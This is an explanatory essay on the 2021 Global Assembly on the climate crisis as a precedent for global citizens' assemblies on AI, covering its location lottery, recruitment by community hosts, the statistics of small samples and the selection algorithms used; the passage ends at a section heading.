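# The 2021 Global Assembly on the climate crisis as a precedent for worldwide citizens' assemblies on AI

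## What the Global Assembly was and how it is known

The Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis was the first citizens' assembly to draw its members from the whole world. Between 7 October and 18 December 2021, about a hundred people, chosen by lottery from the world's population, met online for 68 hours to discuss how humanity could address the crisis "in a fair and effective way". They wrote a declaration, and some of them presented it at COP26, the United Nations climate summit in Glasgow that November. A group of civil society organisations set up the assembly, largely to find out whether it could be done, without being asked to by any government or international body.

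People planning worldwide deliberation about artificial intelligence (AI) look back to the Global Assembly because they face a similar problem. How AI systems should behave matters to people in every country, and no government can settle the question for all of them. One proposal is to ask an assembly chosen by lot from the whole world, which nobody had convened before 2021. Democracy Without Borders, an organisation that campaigns for global democracy, calls the climate assembly a "proof of concept" for later global assemblies on any subject.

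A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lottery who learn about an issue, deliberate and make recommendations. Most are national or local. Climate Assembly UK, a typical case, met in 2020 to advise on how the country should cut its net greenhouse gas emissions to zero. *A Global Citizens' Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Mellier and Wilson, 2023) explains that the British Parliament gave it its mandate; in such cases the sponsoring institution poses the question and later decides what to do with the answers. The lottery, called sortition or civic lottery, usually has two stages, which DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* describes. Organisers first send invitations, often 10,000 to 30,000, to people picked at random. They then draw the final group from those who accept, adjusting the draw so that the group mirrors the population in age, sex, education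 and similar traits. Because no one elects the members, their claim to represent the public rests on resembling it, which political theorists call descriptive representation.

### From a proposal to a founding group

The idea of a global citizens' assembly came from political theory. In *Toward a Deliberative Global Citizens' Assembly*, Dryzek, Bächtiger and Milewicz (2011) started from a common complaint that ordinary people have almost no say in the decisions of international institutions. The best-known remedy was an elected world parliament. They thought this a poor remedy, and *The Global Climate Assembly* (De Pryck, Chalaye and colleagues, 2025) gives their reasons. The United States would resist a rival to its own institutions, and China, which holds no competitive national elections, might see world elections as a threat to its sovereignty. Countries would struggle to agree on an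 electoral system. Each representative would answer to an enormous number of people, and the chamber would probably split along national lines. Choosing members by lottery avoids the need for an election. They also expected people chosen this way to take a longer and less national view than politicians do, since they have no seat to defend. The assembly they proposed could be advisory and deal with a single issue, and it would sit beside existing institutions.

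In *Towards Global Cooperation*, Vlerick (2020) tried to explain why assembly members were likely to take the longer view. A negotiator at a climate summit answers to a national public that would bear the cost of cutting emissions now, while the benefit would be spread over the whole world. Every country therefore gains by leaving the effort to others. The textbook example is a pasture that can feed a hundred sheep, shared by ten shepherds with ten sheep each. A shepherd who adds one animal gets a tenth more wool and loses about a hundredth of his grass, so each shepherd adds animals until the pasture fails. In Vlerick's view, assembly members do not face these incentives. An obvious objection is that they also lack power, since no state has to obey them. Vlerick answers that an assembly could gain influence by gaining legitimacy, which requires that many people have heard of it.

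When these articles appeared, the evidence for their arguments was mixed, and it came from assemblies within single countries or, in a few cases, within the European Union. The organisers of the Global Assembly note in their report, Global Assembly (2022), that members of Climate Assembly UK ranked global fairness 19th among 26 principles. They take this as a reason to bring people from different countries together, but it is at least as good a reason to doubt that sortition alone produces a global outlook.

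The organisers were preparing the assembly by 2019, when United Nations staff began advising them. Participedia's *Global Assembly on the Climate & Ecological Crisis* (2022), an entry in an online catalogue of participation projects, lists the founding partners, including the Innovation for Policy Foundation, which works across Africa; Deliberativa, from Spain; the Sortition Foundation, which specialises in civic lotteries; the Danish Board of Technology; and the University of Canberra's Centre for Deliberative Democracy and Global Governance, where Dryzek is a professor. Green's *'Global Citizens' Assembly' to seek climate change solutions ahead of UN talks* (2020), published by Reuters in December 2020, reported that the organisers wanted 1,000 members. By the launch on 5 October 2021, the number was 100. News reports such as Onmanorama's (2021) compared the project with the national climate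 assemblies of Britain and France.

### How it differed from World Wide Views

The Global Assembly's organisers knew of one earlier project on a comparable scale, World Wide Views on Global Warming, which the Danish Board of Technology coordinated. On 26 September 2009, ahead of the Copenhagen climate summit, it held 44 meetings in 38 countries, with about 100 citizens at each, according to *Results of the World Wide Views on Global Warming*, a summary from the Swiss Academy of Sciences (SCNAT). The roughly 4,000 participants received the same information, voted on the same 12 questions, which its organisers had written beforehand, and drafted recommendations in their own words. Further rounds followed in 2012 and 2015.

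World Wide Views was a network of national meetings. Participants in different countries never spoke with each other, and the event lasted a day, which led at least one researcher cited by De Pryck and colleagues to wonder whether it counted as deliberation. The Global Assembly put people from different countries into the same small groups for weeks and had them write a common text, but it had far fewer participants. Because 4,000 people answered identical questions, World Wide Views could compare regions and report, for instance, that 91% of participants thought a climate deal at Copenhagen was urgent. The Global Assembly's 100 participants, spread over 49 countries, were too few for comparisons of that kind.

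### Timetable, roles and money

The assembly ran in five blocks. The dates and session counts below follow the schedule in the Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly process*.

| Block | Dates in 2021 | Sessions | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7–13 October | 4 | Introductions, family stories, basic facts about climate and biodiversity, first draft of rules for conversation |
| 2 | 14–20 October | 4 | Warming scenarios, ways of cutting emissions, fairness; a vote on the conversation rules |
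| 3 | 21–30 October | 4 | Drafting, reviewing and voting on the text for COP26 |
| 4 | 1–20 November | 2 | Presenting the text in Glasgow, watching the summit online, proposing further topics |
| 5 | 4–18 December | 6 | Work on topics the members had chosen, revision of the text, final vote |

Eight of the 20 sessions were plenaries, held on Saturdays at noon UTC, and the other 12 were in small groups. More than half of them fell in the first 24 days, so members had just over three weeks between meeting one another and voting on what to tell the summit.

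Sources differ on how many members the assembly had and how long it lasted. Many give the planned figure of 100 members. According to the organisers' report, 99 members began and 98 stayed to the end, and the Global Assembly's published process plans use 98. Some sources give the length as 11 weeks and others as 12, and sometimes both figures appear in the same document. The assembly ran from 7 October to 18 December, which is ten weeks and three days and touches eleven calendar weeks, so 11 is the better figure.

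The assembly members deliberated in a body called the Core Assembly, mostly in breakout groups of four to six. Each group had a facilitator to lead the discussion and a notetaker to record it, and a small team of editors merged the notes from all the groups into common drafts. Each member had a community host, a local organisation that recruited candidates near one of the 100 places drawn in the lottery and then enabled the chosen person to take part. Nine cluster facilitators coordinated the hosts by language or region. The Central Circle, ten people from the founding organisations, was responsible for strategy and design. In their evaluation, *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023) found that six of these ten people were based in Europe, three in Africa and one in Asia. A wider core delivery team carried out the practical work. The Knowledge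 and Wisdom Committee advised on the evidence put before members, and a second committee advised on governance and participation. Altogether the organisers count more than 400 individuals and 120 organisations.

The Global Assembly was fairly cheap to run. The organisers raised US$972,535 in 2021, just under $10,000 for each member who began, against a target of $1.2 million. Most of the money came from charitable foundations, including the European Climate Foundation and the UK branch of the Calouste Gulbenkian Foundation, and the Scottish Government gave £100,000. According to the organisers, every funder agreed not to influence the assembly. Because they missed their fundraising target, the organisers prioritised the Core Assembly and cut back on two other strands of the project.

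One of these was the community assemblies, which anyone could hold using a do-it-yourself toolkit and the same learning materials as the Core Assembly. Each lasted three to eight hours, and about 1,300 people in at least 41 countries took part. Local organisers brought the participants together without a lottery. Mellier and Wilson report that more than 400 organisations had registered to run an event, but a turnout of 1,300 suggests that many never did. The Global Assembly's organisers concede that the link between these meetings and the Core Assembly was weak and that they need a better way of collecting what people said. The other strand, the cultural wave, invited artists to make the project known through popular culture. The musician Brian Eno and the designer Nelly Ben Hayoun helped develop it, and the results included poetry, street art and a community quilt in the Philippines.

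Both strands mattered more to the organisers than their size in 2021 suggests. They describe their aim on the Global Assembly's *About us* page as a permanent assembly with over ten million participants a year by 2030, which a body of a hundred people could not reach by itself.

### The evidence

Most of what outsiders know about how the assembly worked internally comes from two reports. Members of the core delivery team wrote the first, published in November 2022. It is the best source for matters that only the organisers could record, such as the budget, the staffing and the steps of the selection process. The team members acknowledge several failings, including a loose organisational structure and too little time for deliberation. But they wanted a permanent assembly and were looking for support, so their judgements of success call for more caution.

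The second report is the University of Canberra's evaluation of June 2023. Sixteen authors from eleven universities wrote it, and they had much better access than evaluators often get. They watched plenaries and breakout groups, read a sample of transcripts, and analysed the information given to members and 56 English-language media articles. They also interviewed people in every main role. The number of interviews is 48 in the body of the report and 63 in the methods appendix. De Pryck and colleagues, who belonged to the same team, later used 63. The appendix lists 13 interviews with assembly members, 17 with community hosts and cluster facilitators, 16 with breakout facilitators, 15 with the Central Circle and founding partners, and two with expert advisers.

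The evaluators interviewed only 13 members and sought out people in precarious conditions, meaning those with little schooling or poor internet access, or those living amid conflict or crime. All 13 came from Asia, Africa, or Latin America and the Caribbean, and nine described their economic situation as difficult. Interviewing such a group is a sensible way to find out how a global assembly can fail the people it most needs to include. It doesn't show how common each problem was, and the evaluators warn against generalising from it. The interviews took place months after the assembly, some a year after, when memories had faded and some former members no longer replied.

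Evaluators and organisers jointly ran six surveys of the whole membership. Response rates were between 70 and 96% in five of them, but only 27% answered the survey after the 30 October session, when members voted on their text for COP26. The surveys are therefore least informative about one of the most important moments. A more serious weakness is that the questionnaires were in English. For roughly 60% of participants, a community host translated the questions and so heard answers that were meant to be anonymous. These participants had to voice any complaint about their host through that host. This is a reason for caution about the organisers' finding that 97% of members called the experience personally valuable.

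The evaluators' independence is less clear. The Global Assembly website describes them as an external team, and none of them made decisions about the assembly's design. But Nicole Curato, the lead author, had chaired the assembly's governance and participation committee, and her research centre in Canberra was a founding partner. Another author had worked as a notetaker. Dryzek, who had proposed such an assembly ten years earlier, wrote the foreword. The assembly set aside no money for evaluation, and Curato recruited the team largely from her centre's network. Someone filed a misconduct complaint at the University of Canberra over her two roles. An independent external assessor found no case to answer, and the Australian Research Council upheld that decision.

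Curato and colleagues disclose all of this and recommend open calls for evaluators in future. Their ties to the project affect how far to trust different parts of the report. They had reasons to want global assemblies to succeed, and some had helped to set up or advocate one on genome editing. Their critical findings, such as that members deferred to experts or that hosts recruited their own friends, therefore deserve considerable trust. Their praise deserves somewhat less, particularly where it is based only on interviews with organisers. The evaluation did not cover the community assemblies or the cultural wave at all, so nearly all the evidence on those two strands comes from the organisers.

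## How 100 places were drawn from the world's population

Organisers of a national citizens' assembly usually draw names from a list of people or addresses. No such list covers the whole world, so the organisers of the Global Assembly drew places first and then looked for people. Some national assemblies have also drawn places first. *How Sortition works*, from the Citizens' Assembly "Germany's role in the world", describes a random selection of municipalities and then of citizens. In the Global Assembly, community hosts were responsible for finding the people.

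Another reason for avoiding census databases and electoral registers, according to Participedia, is that they tend to miss refugees, nomads, migrants and homeless people. Population maps share some of this weakness because they generally start from census counts. But omissions do less harm on a map, because a recruiter working near a chosen location may still meet people the census missed, while nobody can be drawn from a register that leaves them out.

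### From a population map to 100 points

The first draw, the location lottery, used a NASA database of population density. Such databases divide the earth's surface into a grid of small cells and estimate how many people live in each one. An algorithm picked 100 points at random, weighted by population. In the simplest form of such a draw, a cell's chance of being picked each time equals its share of the world's population. In a world of 7.8 billion people, a cell with 1,000 inhabitants has a chance of about 1 in 7.8 million on each draw, or 1 in 78,000 over 100 draws. The chances of all the cells in a country add up, so a country with 3% of the world's population would get three of the 100 points on average.

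Community hosts could recruit members up to 200 kilometres from each point drawn by the lottery, an area of about 126,000 square kilometres, nearly the size of Greece. The lottery therefore determined which part of the world a member came from, but not which town or village.

Sources disagree about the date of the location lottery. Curato and colleagues put it in July 2021, but the organisers give 24 June in the Global Assembly's *How we will select the participants*. June is more likely to be right, because the organisers ran the lottery and wrote that page soon afterwards, before they had found the community hosts. The members were chosen in the second lottery, which UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the United Nations, dates to 27 September.

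The organisers streamed a live draw on Facebook and put the code on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to the Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly*, the data were also free to use. Open code and data let outsiders check what chance each place had. A live draw guards against organisers running a fair lottery several times and keeping the set of places they like best.

The origin of the method is disputed. Deborah W.A. Foulkes, an independent researcher, writes in a Participedia profile under her name that she designed the population-weighted draw of places. She says that the Sortition Foundation received her written proposal in July 2020, programmed the method for the Global Assembly and claimed sole authorship. This is one side's account. Curato and colleagues mention the dispute in a footnote but did not investigate it.

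### Where the points fell

Curato and colleagues list the points by country. The table groups their figures, with each country's percentage of the world's population in brackets.

| Points each | Countries and territories |
|---|---|
| 18 | China (18.2), India (17.8) |
| 5 | United States (4.3) |
| 4 | Indonesia (3.5) |
| 3 | Brazil (2.8), Pakistan (2.7), Nigeria (2.6) |
| 2 | Bangladesh (2.2), Russia (1.8), Philippines (1.4), Democratic Republic of the Congo (1.1) |
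| 1 | 38 others, from Ethiopia (1.5) to Singapore and the Palestinian Territories (0.07 each) |

The distribution of points by continent matched that of the world's population almost exactly. Asia had 59 of the 100 points and about 60% of the world's people, Africa had 18 points and 17%, Europe 10 and 10%, and Latin America and the Caribbean 8 and 8%. Northern America, with just under 5% of the world's people, had five points, all in the United States. Oceania, with about half a per cent, had none. The organisers' launch press release, Global Assembly (2021), describes the algorithm as "based on population density and geographical distribution", which may mean the organisers balanced the regions deliberately.

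The match by country was much looser. The 49 countries and territories with at least one point contain 78% of the world's people. Australia, Canada and South Africa had no points, nor did Japan, Mexico and Vietnam, which each have more than 1% of the world's population and so would get at least one on average. Curato and colleagues point out that the Bahamas, Puerto Rico, Haiti and the Pacific islands, which are among the places climate change has hit hardest, also had none. Much of this was luck. Haiti has about as many people as Belgium or Cuba, which each got a point.

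### How the cap worked

Curato and colleagues report that the organisers capped the points each country could get in the population-weighted draw, so that populous countries would not be over-represented. They do not give the limit, but the results suggest that it was each country's percentage of the world's population, rounded up to the next whole number, because no country received more than that. India, with 17.77%, got 18 points, and the United States, with 4.26%, got five. None of the 33 countries and territories on the list with less than 1% got more than one.

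China and India could each have received 18 points without a cap. In an uncapped draw of n points, a country with a share p of the world's population gets np points on average, with a standard deviation of √(np(1−p)). For China, the average is 18.2 points and the standard deviation is about 3.9, so any result from 14 to 22 would be unremarkable. 18 is about the most likely number for each country. An uncapped draw would give both of them exactly 18 only about 1% of the time, which is suggestive of a cap, but any other exact pair would be improbable too.

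The smaller countries are better evidence of a cap. Without one, the United Kingdom, with 0.86% of the world's people, would get two or more points in about 21% of draws, and Thailand, with 0.90%, in about 23%. Dozens of other countries would each have a smaller chance, but in a typical draw a few of them would get a second point. Fewer than one in 10,000 uncapped draws would keep every country within its rounded-up share. The organisers therefore almost certainly applied roughly this kind of limit, and it restricted mid-sized countries such as Thailand as well as the largest ones.

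The easiest way to apply such a limit is to discard any point that falls in a country already at its limit, and draw again. This makes individual chances slightly unequal. Without a cap, Thailand would average 0.9 points, counting the draws in which it got two or three. With a limit of one, those extra points go to countries that still have room, and Thailand's average falls. People in very small countries gain, because their countries hardly ever reach the limit. The cap is consistent with the organisers' stated principle that "anyone on the planet could be chosen", which is weaker than an equal chance for everyone.

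Specialists in sortition regard some trade-off like this as normal. The Ash Center's policy brief *Mini-Public Selection* (2023) argues that random selection gives a panel legitimacy because every member of society has some chance of taking part, while the need to match the population limits which panels are acceptable. Many methods satisfy both demands, but they distribute the chances of selection differently. The Sortition Foundation adds that the public should be able to understand the method, and suggests that this may justify giving up a little mathematical fairness. A cap at the rounded-up share is easy to understand because it can be explained in one sentence.

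The cap's weakness is that it has no matching minimum. It stopped India from getting 25 points, but Japan still got none. A minimum equal to each country's share of the 100 points, rounded down, would have guaranteed a point to every country with at least 1% of the world's people. The 2021 draw fell short of that minimum only in Japan, Mexico and Vietnam, so moving three points would have met it.

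### What a sample of 100 leaves out

Even a fair draw of 100 people misses most small groups. If a group makes up a share p of humanity, an uncapped draw of n people includes none of its members with probability (1−p)ⁿ. For a group of 1%, about 78 million people, this probability is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. The table gives the probability for such a group and for two countries that had no seat in 2021, in an assembly of 100 and in two larger sizes that organisers have considered since. The last row gives the margin of error for an evenly split vote.

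| | 100 members | 300 members | 1,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group with 1% of humanity: no seat | 37% | 5% | under 0.01% |
| Australia (0.33%): no seat | 72% | 37% | 4% |
| Haiti (0.15%): no seat | 86% | 64% | 22% |
| Margin of error on a 50% vote | 10 points | 6 points | 3 points |

A cap with redrawing would lower the figures for small countries somewhat, but an assembly of 100 would still usually have nobody from Australia and nearly always nobody from Haiti. The calculation also applies to groups not defined by country, such as speakers of a minority language or people with a rare disability, unless the organisers set a quota for them.

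The margin of error comes from opinion polling and needs more care here. Suppose that 50 of 100 members vote for a sentence in a declaration. If the members are a simple random sample, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points, and the 95% margin is about twice that. Support in the population they were drawn from could plausibly be anywhere between 40 and 60%. A narrow vote in such an assembly is therefore very weak evidence of whether most people would agree.

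Sampling error is less likely to reverse a lopsided vote than a close one. A worldwide assembly on food and climate met in 2026 with 105 members and adopted 22 recommendations. In Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world's food and climate agenda* (2026), Rich Wilson, one of the organisers, reports that each passed with at least 85% support. The margin of error on 85% of 105 people is about seven points, so sampling error alone could not plausibly turn such a majority into a minority.

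The population that the 85% refers to is harder to identify. Wilson also reports that support for protecting forests and phasing down industrial animal farming shifted by 29 points over the deliberations. By the time the members voted, their opinions were at best a sample of what the world would think if everyone went through the same 42 hours of meetings with the same speakers and facilitators, rather than of what the world actually thought. Nobody can observe what the world would think under those conditions, and different speakers might have led members to different opinions.

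The formula also assumes that people vote independently, but deliberation is meant to let them influence each other. If, for illustration, members met in groups of five and votes within a group had a correlation of 0.2, the 100 votes would carry as much information as about 56 independent ones, and the margin of error would grow from 10 points to 13. Influences that reach everyone, such as a persuasive video or an editor's choice of words, add further uncertainty that more members would not reduce. The people recruited by community hosts were also not a simple random sample of their areas.

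While the Global Assembly was under way, a commenter whom others call Keith distinguished voting from making proposals in a discussion below *The Core Assembly* (2021), a post on the sortition blog Equality by Lot. He argued that a large enough random sample can vote on the public's behalf because the result would be about the same whichever citizens were drawn. The law of large numbers does not apply to proposals and speeches, he said, because they come from individuals. If one eloquent member suggests an idea that the rest adopt, a second assembly without that member might never consider it. He concluded that an assembly that sets its own agenda is a small ruling group that happens to be chosen by lottery.

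The argument has some force against the Global Assembly, because its members helped to write a text as well as voting on it. It would have much more force if the assembly's decisions had been binding. The assembly was advisory, so an idea that only one member in a hundred would have thought of could still be good, and its recipients could judge it on its merits. However, the organisers cannot present such a text as a measurement of world opinion.

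These objections apply less to the chances of having no seat, which concern who is in the meeting rather than what the world thinks. Without a Pacific islander, no member can describe from experience what a rising sea does to an atoll. One member from Australia, however, could tell the others about bushfires but could not represent the opinions of 26 million Australians. Even China's 18 members would give a margin of error of about 23 percentage points on an evenly split question.

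### Other ways to spread the places

The most obvious remedy is a larger assembly. After scaling down to 100 members, the organisers wrote that they still hoped to run the location lottery with 1,000 points in future. Democracy Without Borders reported in September 2024 that a successor, the Global Citizens' Assembly, planned a core of only 300 people, and the assembly that met in 2026 had 105.

The Global Citizens' Assembly's *Global assemblies* explains the small number by saying that a smaller group allows "better, intimate conversations". This is not fully convincing, because members in 2021 mostly talked in breakout groups, and a conversation among five people would be just as intimate in an assembly of 1,000. The difficulty with 1,000 members would come afterwards, when editors had to merge notes from some 200 groups instead of 20. The organisers would also need a community host at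 each of 1,000 points. At the 2021 cost of just under $10,000 per member, the assembly would cost nearly $10 million, less any savings from scale.

A commenter on the blog, Yoram, also objected that the organisers mentioned the plan for 1,000 members in passing, as if it were clearly a good idea, and gave no reason for it. The table above shows one possible reason, but it applies mainly to close votes and small countries. Another commenter, Terry, argued in a general defence of sortition that many random groups could take turns making decisions. Repeating the location lottery for each group would have some of the same effect as a larger assembly. Ten successive assemblies of 100 would give Australia the same 96% chance of at least one seat as a single assembly of 1,000, although it would still have no seat in most of the ten.

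Reserving seats costs less than adding them, and national organisers do it routinely. Scientific American's *Citizens' Assemblies Are Upgrading Democracy* describes how Climate Assembly UK reserved 88 of its 110 seats for people in urban areas, because about 80% of the British population lives there. A worldwide assembly could guarantee each region a seat in the same way, but the result would depend heavily on how finely the organisers divided the map. UN statisticians divide the world into 22 subregions. The 2021 draw reached 16 of them and missed southern Africa, Central America (which includes Mexico) and all four parts of Oceania. Central America has 2.3% of the world's population, so a guaranteed seat there would only correct bad luck. Micronesia has only about half a million people, so a guaranteed seat would give each of them roughly 140 times the average person's chance of being selected.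 A single seat for the whole of Oceania would give its people a little under twice the average chance.

Organisers can also keep the lottery and give some places extra weight, but small adjustments achieve little for small populations. If an algorithm counted every Haitian twice, Haiti's chance of getting at least one of 100 seats would rise from 14% to about 26%. To raise that chance to 95%, the algorithm would have to count every Haitian about 20 times. If organisers want to favour the people whom climate change affects most, reserving a seat is simpler and more honest than using a weight of 20. Extra weight makes more sense for a large category, such as all climate-vulnerable countries together, where it can shift several seats without guaranteeing one to any particular country.

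The organisers of the 2026 assembly combined several of these methods. *The Civic Assembly*, published by the Global Citizens' Assembly, describes a lottery in September 2025 that again used NASA data and aimed to give everyone in the world a near-equal chance. The organisers set maximum quotas for countries and UN regions, required at least 60 countries, and gave the most climate-vulnerable countries a slightly higher allowance.

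In 2021, the 100 places went to people from 49 countries, so 51 places were a country's second or later. The 60-country rule allows at most 45 such places out of 105. Populous countries as a group therefore gave up at least six places so that at least 11 more countries could take part. This seems a good exchange for a body too small to measure opinion precisely, since a nineteenth member from India is likely to add less to the discussion than a first from Mexico.

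All these methods sample mainly by place. *How to constitute global citizens' forums* compares random selection with approaches that prioritise other criteria, including demographic diversity, the range of viewpoints and how strongly an issue affects people. Two neighbours in Lagos may disagree more about an issue than either does with someone in Jakarta, and adjusting a population map won't account for that. In 2021 the organisers left such differences to the recruiters around each point and to the second lottery.

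## How members were recruited and chosen around each point

The location lottery produced 100 pairs of coordinates, and the organisers had about three months to recruit one member for each. They could not run recruitment centrally, so they looked for a community host near each point. This was an organisation that local people already trusted, such as a library, sports club, faith group or co-working space.

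### Finding a host

According to Curato and colleagues, the organisers looked for hosts through an open call, professional contacts and cold calls. Participedia lists nine regional partners that did the recruiting, among them the Centre for Environment Education in India, Delibera in Brazil and the Shimmer SDG Hub in China. Searching through contacts was quick, but it probably favoured organisations already in the organisers' civil society networks. Some hosts were also far from their point, which made it harder to recruit in person.

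Under the Global Assembly's *Terms of Reference for Community Hosts*, each host received a grant of $3,500, including a $700 stipend for the member. The other $2,800 paid for the host's work from August to December. The first task was to find candidates by 8 September, so even a host that started on 1 August had less than six weeks to attend training and recruit. The Global Citizens' Assembly, which met in 2026, also used hosts but gave its regional teams from September to December 2025 to find them.

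### The rules for recruiting

Each host had to find four to six people who lived within 200 kilometres of the point and would agree to take part. The terms of reference called for equal numbers of men and women and a range of ages, economic backgrounds and views on climate. Curato and colleagues mention a more exact instruction to find four people who thought climate change was an emergency and two who did not.

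The organisers wanted hosts to knock on doors or approach people in the street. The Global Assembly explained that recruiters can use these methods anywhere in the world and can reach people who have no mobile phone or formal address. The separate Participant Recruitment Protocol required at least two degrees of separation between the host and the assembly member. A friend is usually counted as one degree away and a friend's friend as two, so hosts could not put forward people they knew.

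A host could also start a phone tree, in which contacts suggest people who suggest others, until the chain reaches someone far enough removed from the host. The organisers supplied calling scripts, flyers and emails in English, which volunteers translated. Phone trees are cheaper and safer than door-knocking, but they favour phone owners, a bias the organisers had wanted to avoid.

### What hosts did when the rules failed

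Mellier and Wilson, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2023), say that hosts selected people "through random door knocking and on-street engagement". That was the plan, but recruitment was less random in practice. All the members Curato and colleagues interviewed confirmed that they came from a pool of local candidates, but several already knew their host. Some had met the host on a language course, others had worked with them in civil society organisations, and a few called the host a friend.

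The hosts had good reasons for departing from the protocol. They were recruiting at the height of the Covid-19 pandemic, when lockdown rules in many communities made door-knocking impossible. Elsewhere, sparse population, poor internet access and armed conflict hindered recruitment. Hosts in authoritarian countries found it difficult to approach strangers about a political event. One host in a Latin American city said recruiting in the street might work in Europe but refused to do it locally, because any stranger might be a criminal. The host thought it safer to ask people they already knew, such as a sister or the father of a domestic worker.

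The required mix of candidates made recruitment harder. Some hosts could not persuade elderly people to take part, and others could not find anyone who doubted climate change. Hosts who still lack such candidates near the deadline are likely to ask their friends, and some did invite relatives of their friends or acquaintances. These people may satisfy the two-degree rule, depending on how one counts, but they were not chosen at random.

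*Global facilitation revisited*, by Morán, Stasiak and colleagues, describes the local recruitment as "snowball sampling", which means finding participants through the contacts of people already involved. All four authors had worked on the Canberra evaluation. In a description reproduced by Equality by Lot, the organisers said that hosts had mostly used street conversations and door-knocking. The Canberra evaluation cannot show how common each method was, because its member interviews focused on people in precarious conditions, where hosts would have had the most trouble following the protocol.

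Nobody in the evaluation treats the departures as misconduct. The founding partner responsible for the location lottery told the evaluators that "perfection is the enemy of the good". That is a fair defence of the hosts, who had little time and money. The design is harder to defend on those grounds, because it gave 100 organisations the same instructions whether they were recruiting in a Latin American city, a war zone or a European suburb.

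### Why the pool had 675 people

If each of the hundred hosts had recruited four to six candidates, the pool would have had 400 to 600 people. It had 675, or 6.75 per point. Curato and colleagues give both figures without commenting on the discrepancy. The simplest explanation is that some hosts signed up more than six, since four to six was only the "recommended" number in the organisers' description on Equality by Lot. If other hosts stopped at four or five, some must have signed up well over six.

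The second lottery chose one member per point, however many candidates there were. A candidate's chance of selection therefore averaged 25% at a point with four candidates, and would have averaged 10% at a point with ten. A larger pool mainly gave the organisers more freedom to meet their quotas.

### How the second lottery worked

The organisers wanted the whole group to match the world's population in sex, age, education and attitude to climate change. A separate draw at each of the 100 points would have been simplest, but the combined result could easily have missed those targets, so the choice at one point had to depend on the choices at the others.

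Suppose, for example, that an assembly has three points, and that each host has found two candidates, one with a university degree and one without. The organisers set a quota of at most one graduate. If they toss a coin at each point, there are eight possible groups. Four meet the quota, one with no graduates and three with a single graduate. The other four break it because they have two or three graduates.

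The organisers still have to choose among the valid groups. If they give all four the same chance, each graduate has a 25% chance of being selected, because each appears in only one group, and each non-graduate has a 75% chance. They could also rule out the group with no graduates and give each of the other three a one-in-three chance. This raises each graduate's chance to 33% and lowers each non-graduate's to 67%. No method can give all three graduates a higher chance than that, because the quota allows them at most one seat, so some inequality remains.

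With 675 candidates and several quotas there are far too many valid groups to list, so the organisers needed software. The Sortition Foundation's *Committee Selection Algorithms* (2026) explains how its current programs set up the problem. Each candidate i has a variable xᵢ, which is 1 if the person gets a seat and 0 if not. For a group of 100, the constraints are:

- Σ xᵢ = 100, summed over all candidates;
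- minimum ≤ Σ xᵢ ≤ maximum, summed over the candidates in each category, such as women or people over 60.

The rule of one member per point can also be written as a quota, with a minimum and a maximum of one member from the candidates at each point. If no group satisfies every constraint, the current software suggests the smallest changes to the quotas that would make a selection possible.

Algorithms differ in how they choose among the valid groups. An older one, LEGACY, fills the seats one at a time, each time drawing at random from the category most at risk of missing its minimum. In *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) ran LEGACY on data from ten real assemblies. In nine of them, some volunteers had almost no chance of being selected. In the largest pool, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 seats. Equal odds would have given each person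 a 6.4% chance, but LEGACY gave the least favoured volunteer at most 0.03%.

Their own algorithm, LEXIMIN, raises the lowest chance of selection as far as the quotas allow, then the second lowest, and so on. It builds a manageable list of valid groups, assigns each a probability, and draws one. In the example above, it would give each graduate a 33% chance. In the pool of 1,727, it raised the lowest chance to 2.6%.

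The Global Assembly probably used LEXIMIN. The organisers name the program, StratifySelect, but not the algorithm they ran in it. The Sortition Foundation's *Democratic Lottery Selection & Stratification* calls the program "as fair as possible" in the sense used by Flanigan and colleagues, who report that the foundation had used LEXIMIN for more than 40 panels by June 2021, three months before the second lottery. LEXIMIN would be a less obvious choice today because the default in the foundation's *Sortition Algorithms Documentation* is maximin, a simpler relative that only raises the lowest chance of selection. LEXIMIN remains available but needs commercially licensed software.

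*Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) later pointed out that LEXIMIN raises low chances of selection without regard to high ones, so people can gain by misreporting their traits. In a pool with few climate sceptics, for instance, a candidate could greatly improve their chances by pretending to be one. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) proposes making the draw as random as the quotas permit. Without further conditions, this means giving every group that meets the quotas the same chance, which in the example takes the graduates back to 25%. There is no agreement on which method is fairest. For the Global Assembly, the choice of method matters less than how people got into the pool.

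### How closely the members matched the targets

The table shows the targets and results that Curato and colleagues report, as percentages. The age targets cover only people aged 15 and over.

| Trait | Category | Target | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Female | 49.6 | 50 |
| | Male | 50.4 | 49 |
| | Other or non-binary | none | 1 |
| Age | Under 25 | 20.6 | 20 |
| | 25–39 | 30.1 | 31 |
| | 40–59 | 31.1 | 32 |
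| | 60 and over | 18.1 | 17 |
| Education | Never attended school, or left before 12 | 32.5 | 32 |
| | Left school at 12 to 19 | 51.5 | 47 |
| | Left at 20 or over | 16.0 | 21 |
| "Is climate change a global crisis?" | Yes | 58.9 | 60 |
| | No | 33.1 | 32 |
| | Don't know | 8.0 | 8 |

The evaluation prints the first education category as two rows, "Never attended school" and "Left school aged less than 12", each with a target of 32.5% and a result of 32%. These must be a single category, because counting both rows would bring the education targets to 132.5% and the results to 132%, instead of 100% each.

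Most results are within 1.5 percentage points of the target. Education is the exception. People who had studied until at least age 20 took 21 places instead of 16, leaving fewer for those who had left school in their teens. This may be partly because the terms of reference listed age, economic background and climate views as things for hosts to vary, but not schooling. The second lottery could draw only from the people hosts had found.

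Sources disagree about whether the organisers also balanced the members by income. Participedia lists income among the controlled traits, but the evaluation's table has no row for it and labels education a "socio-economic proxy". Either way, Participedia reports that 35% of the members were not fully literate and that most earned less than $10 a day.

The result for climate attitudes needs more caution. About a third of those selected did not think climate change was a global crisis, a high proportion for a climate assembly. Yet Curato and colleagues found that climate denial did not feature in the deliberations. Members may have changed their minds or kept quiet. Many of those who answered "no" may also have accepted that the climate was changing but not regarded it as a crisis. The quota balanced answers to one survey question, and members' opinions may have varied less than their answers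 did.

### The unknown step in a member's chances

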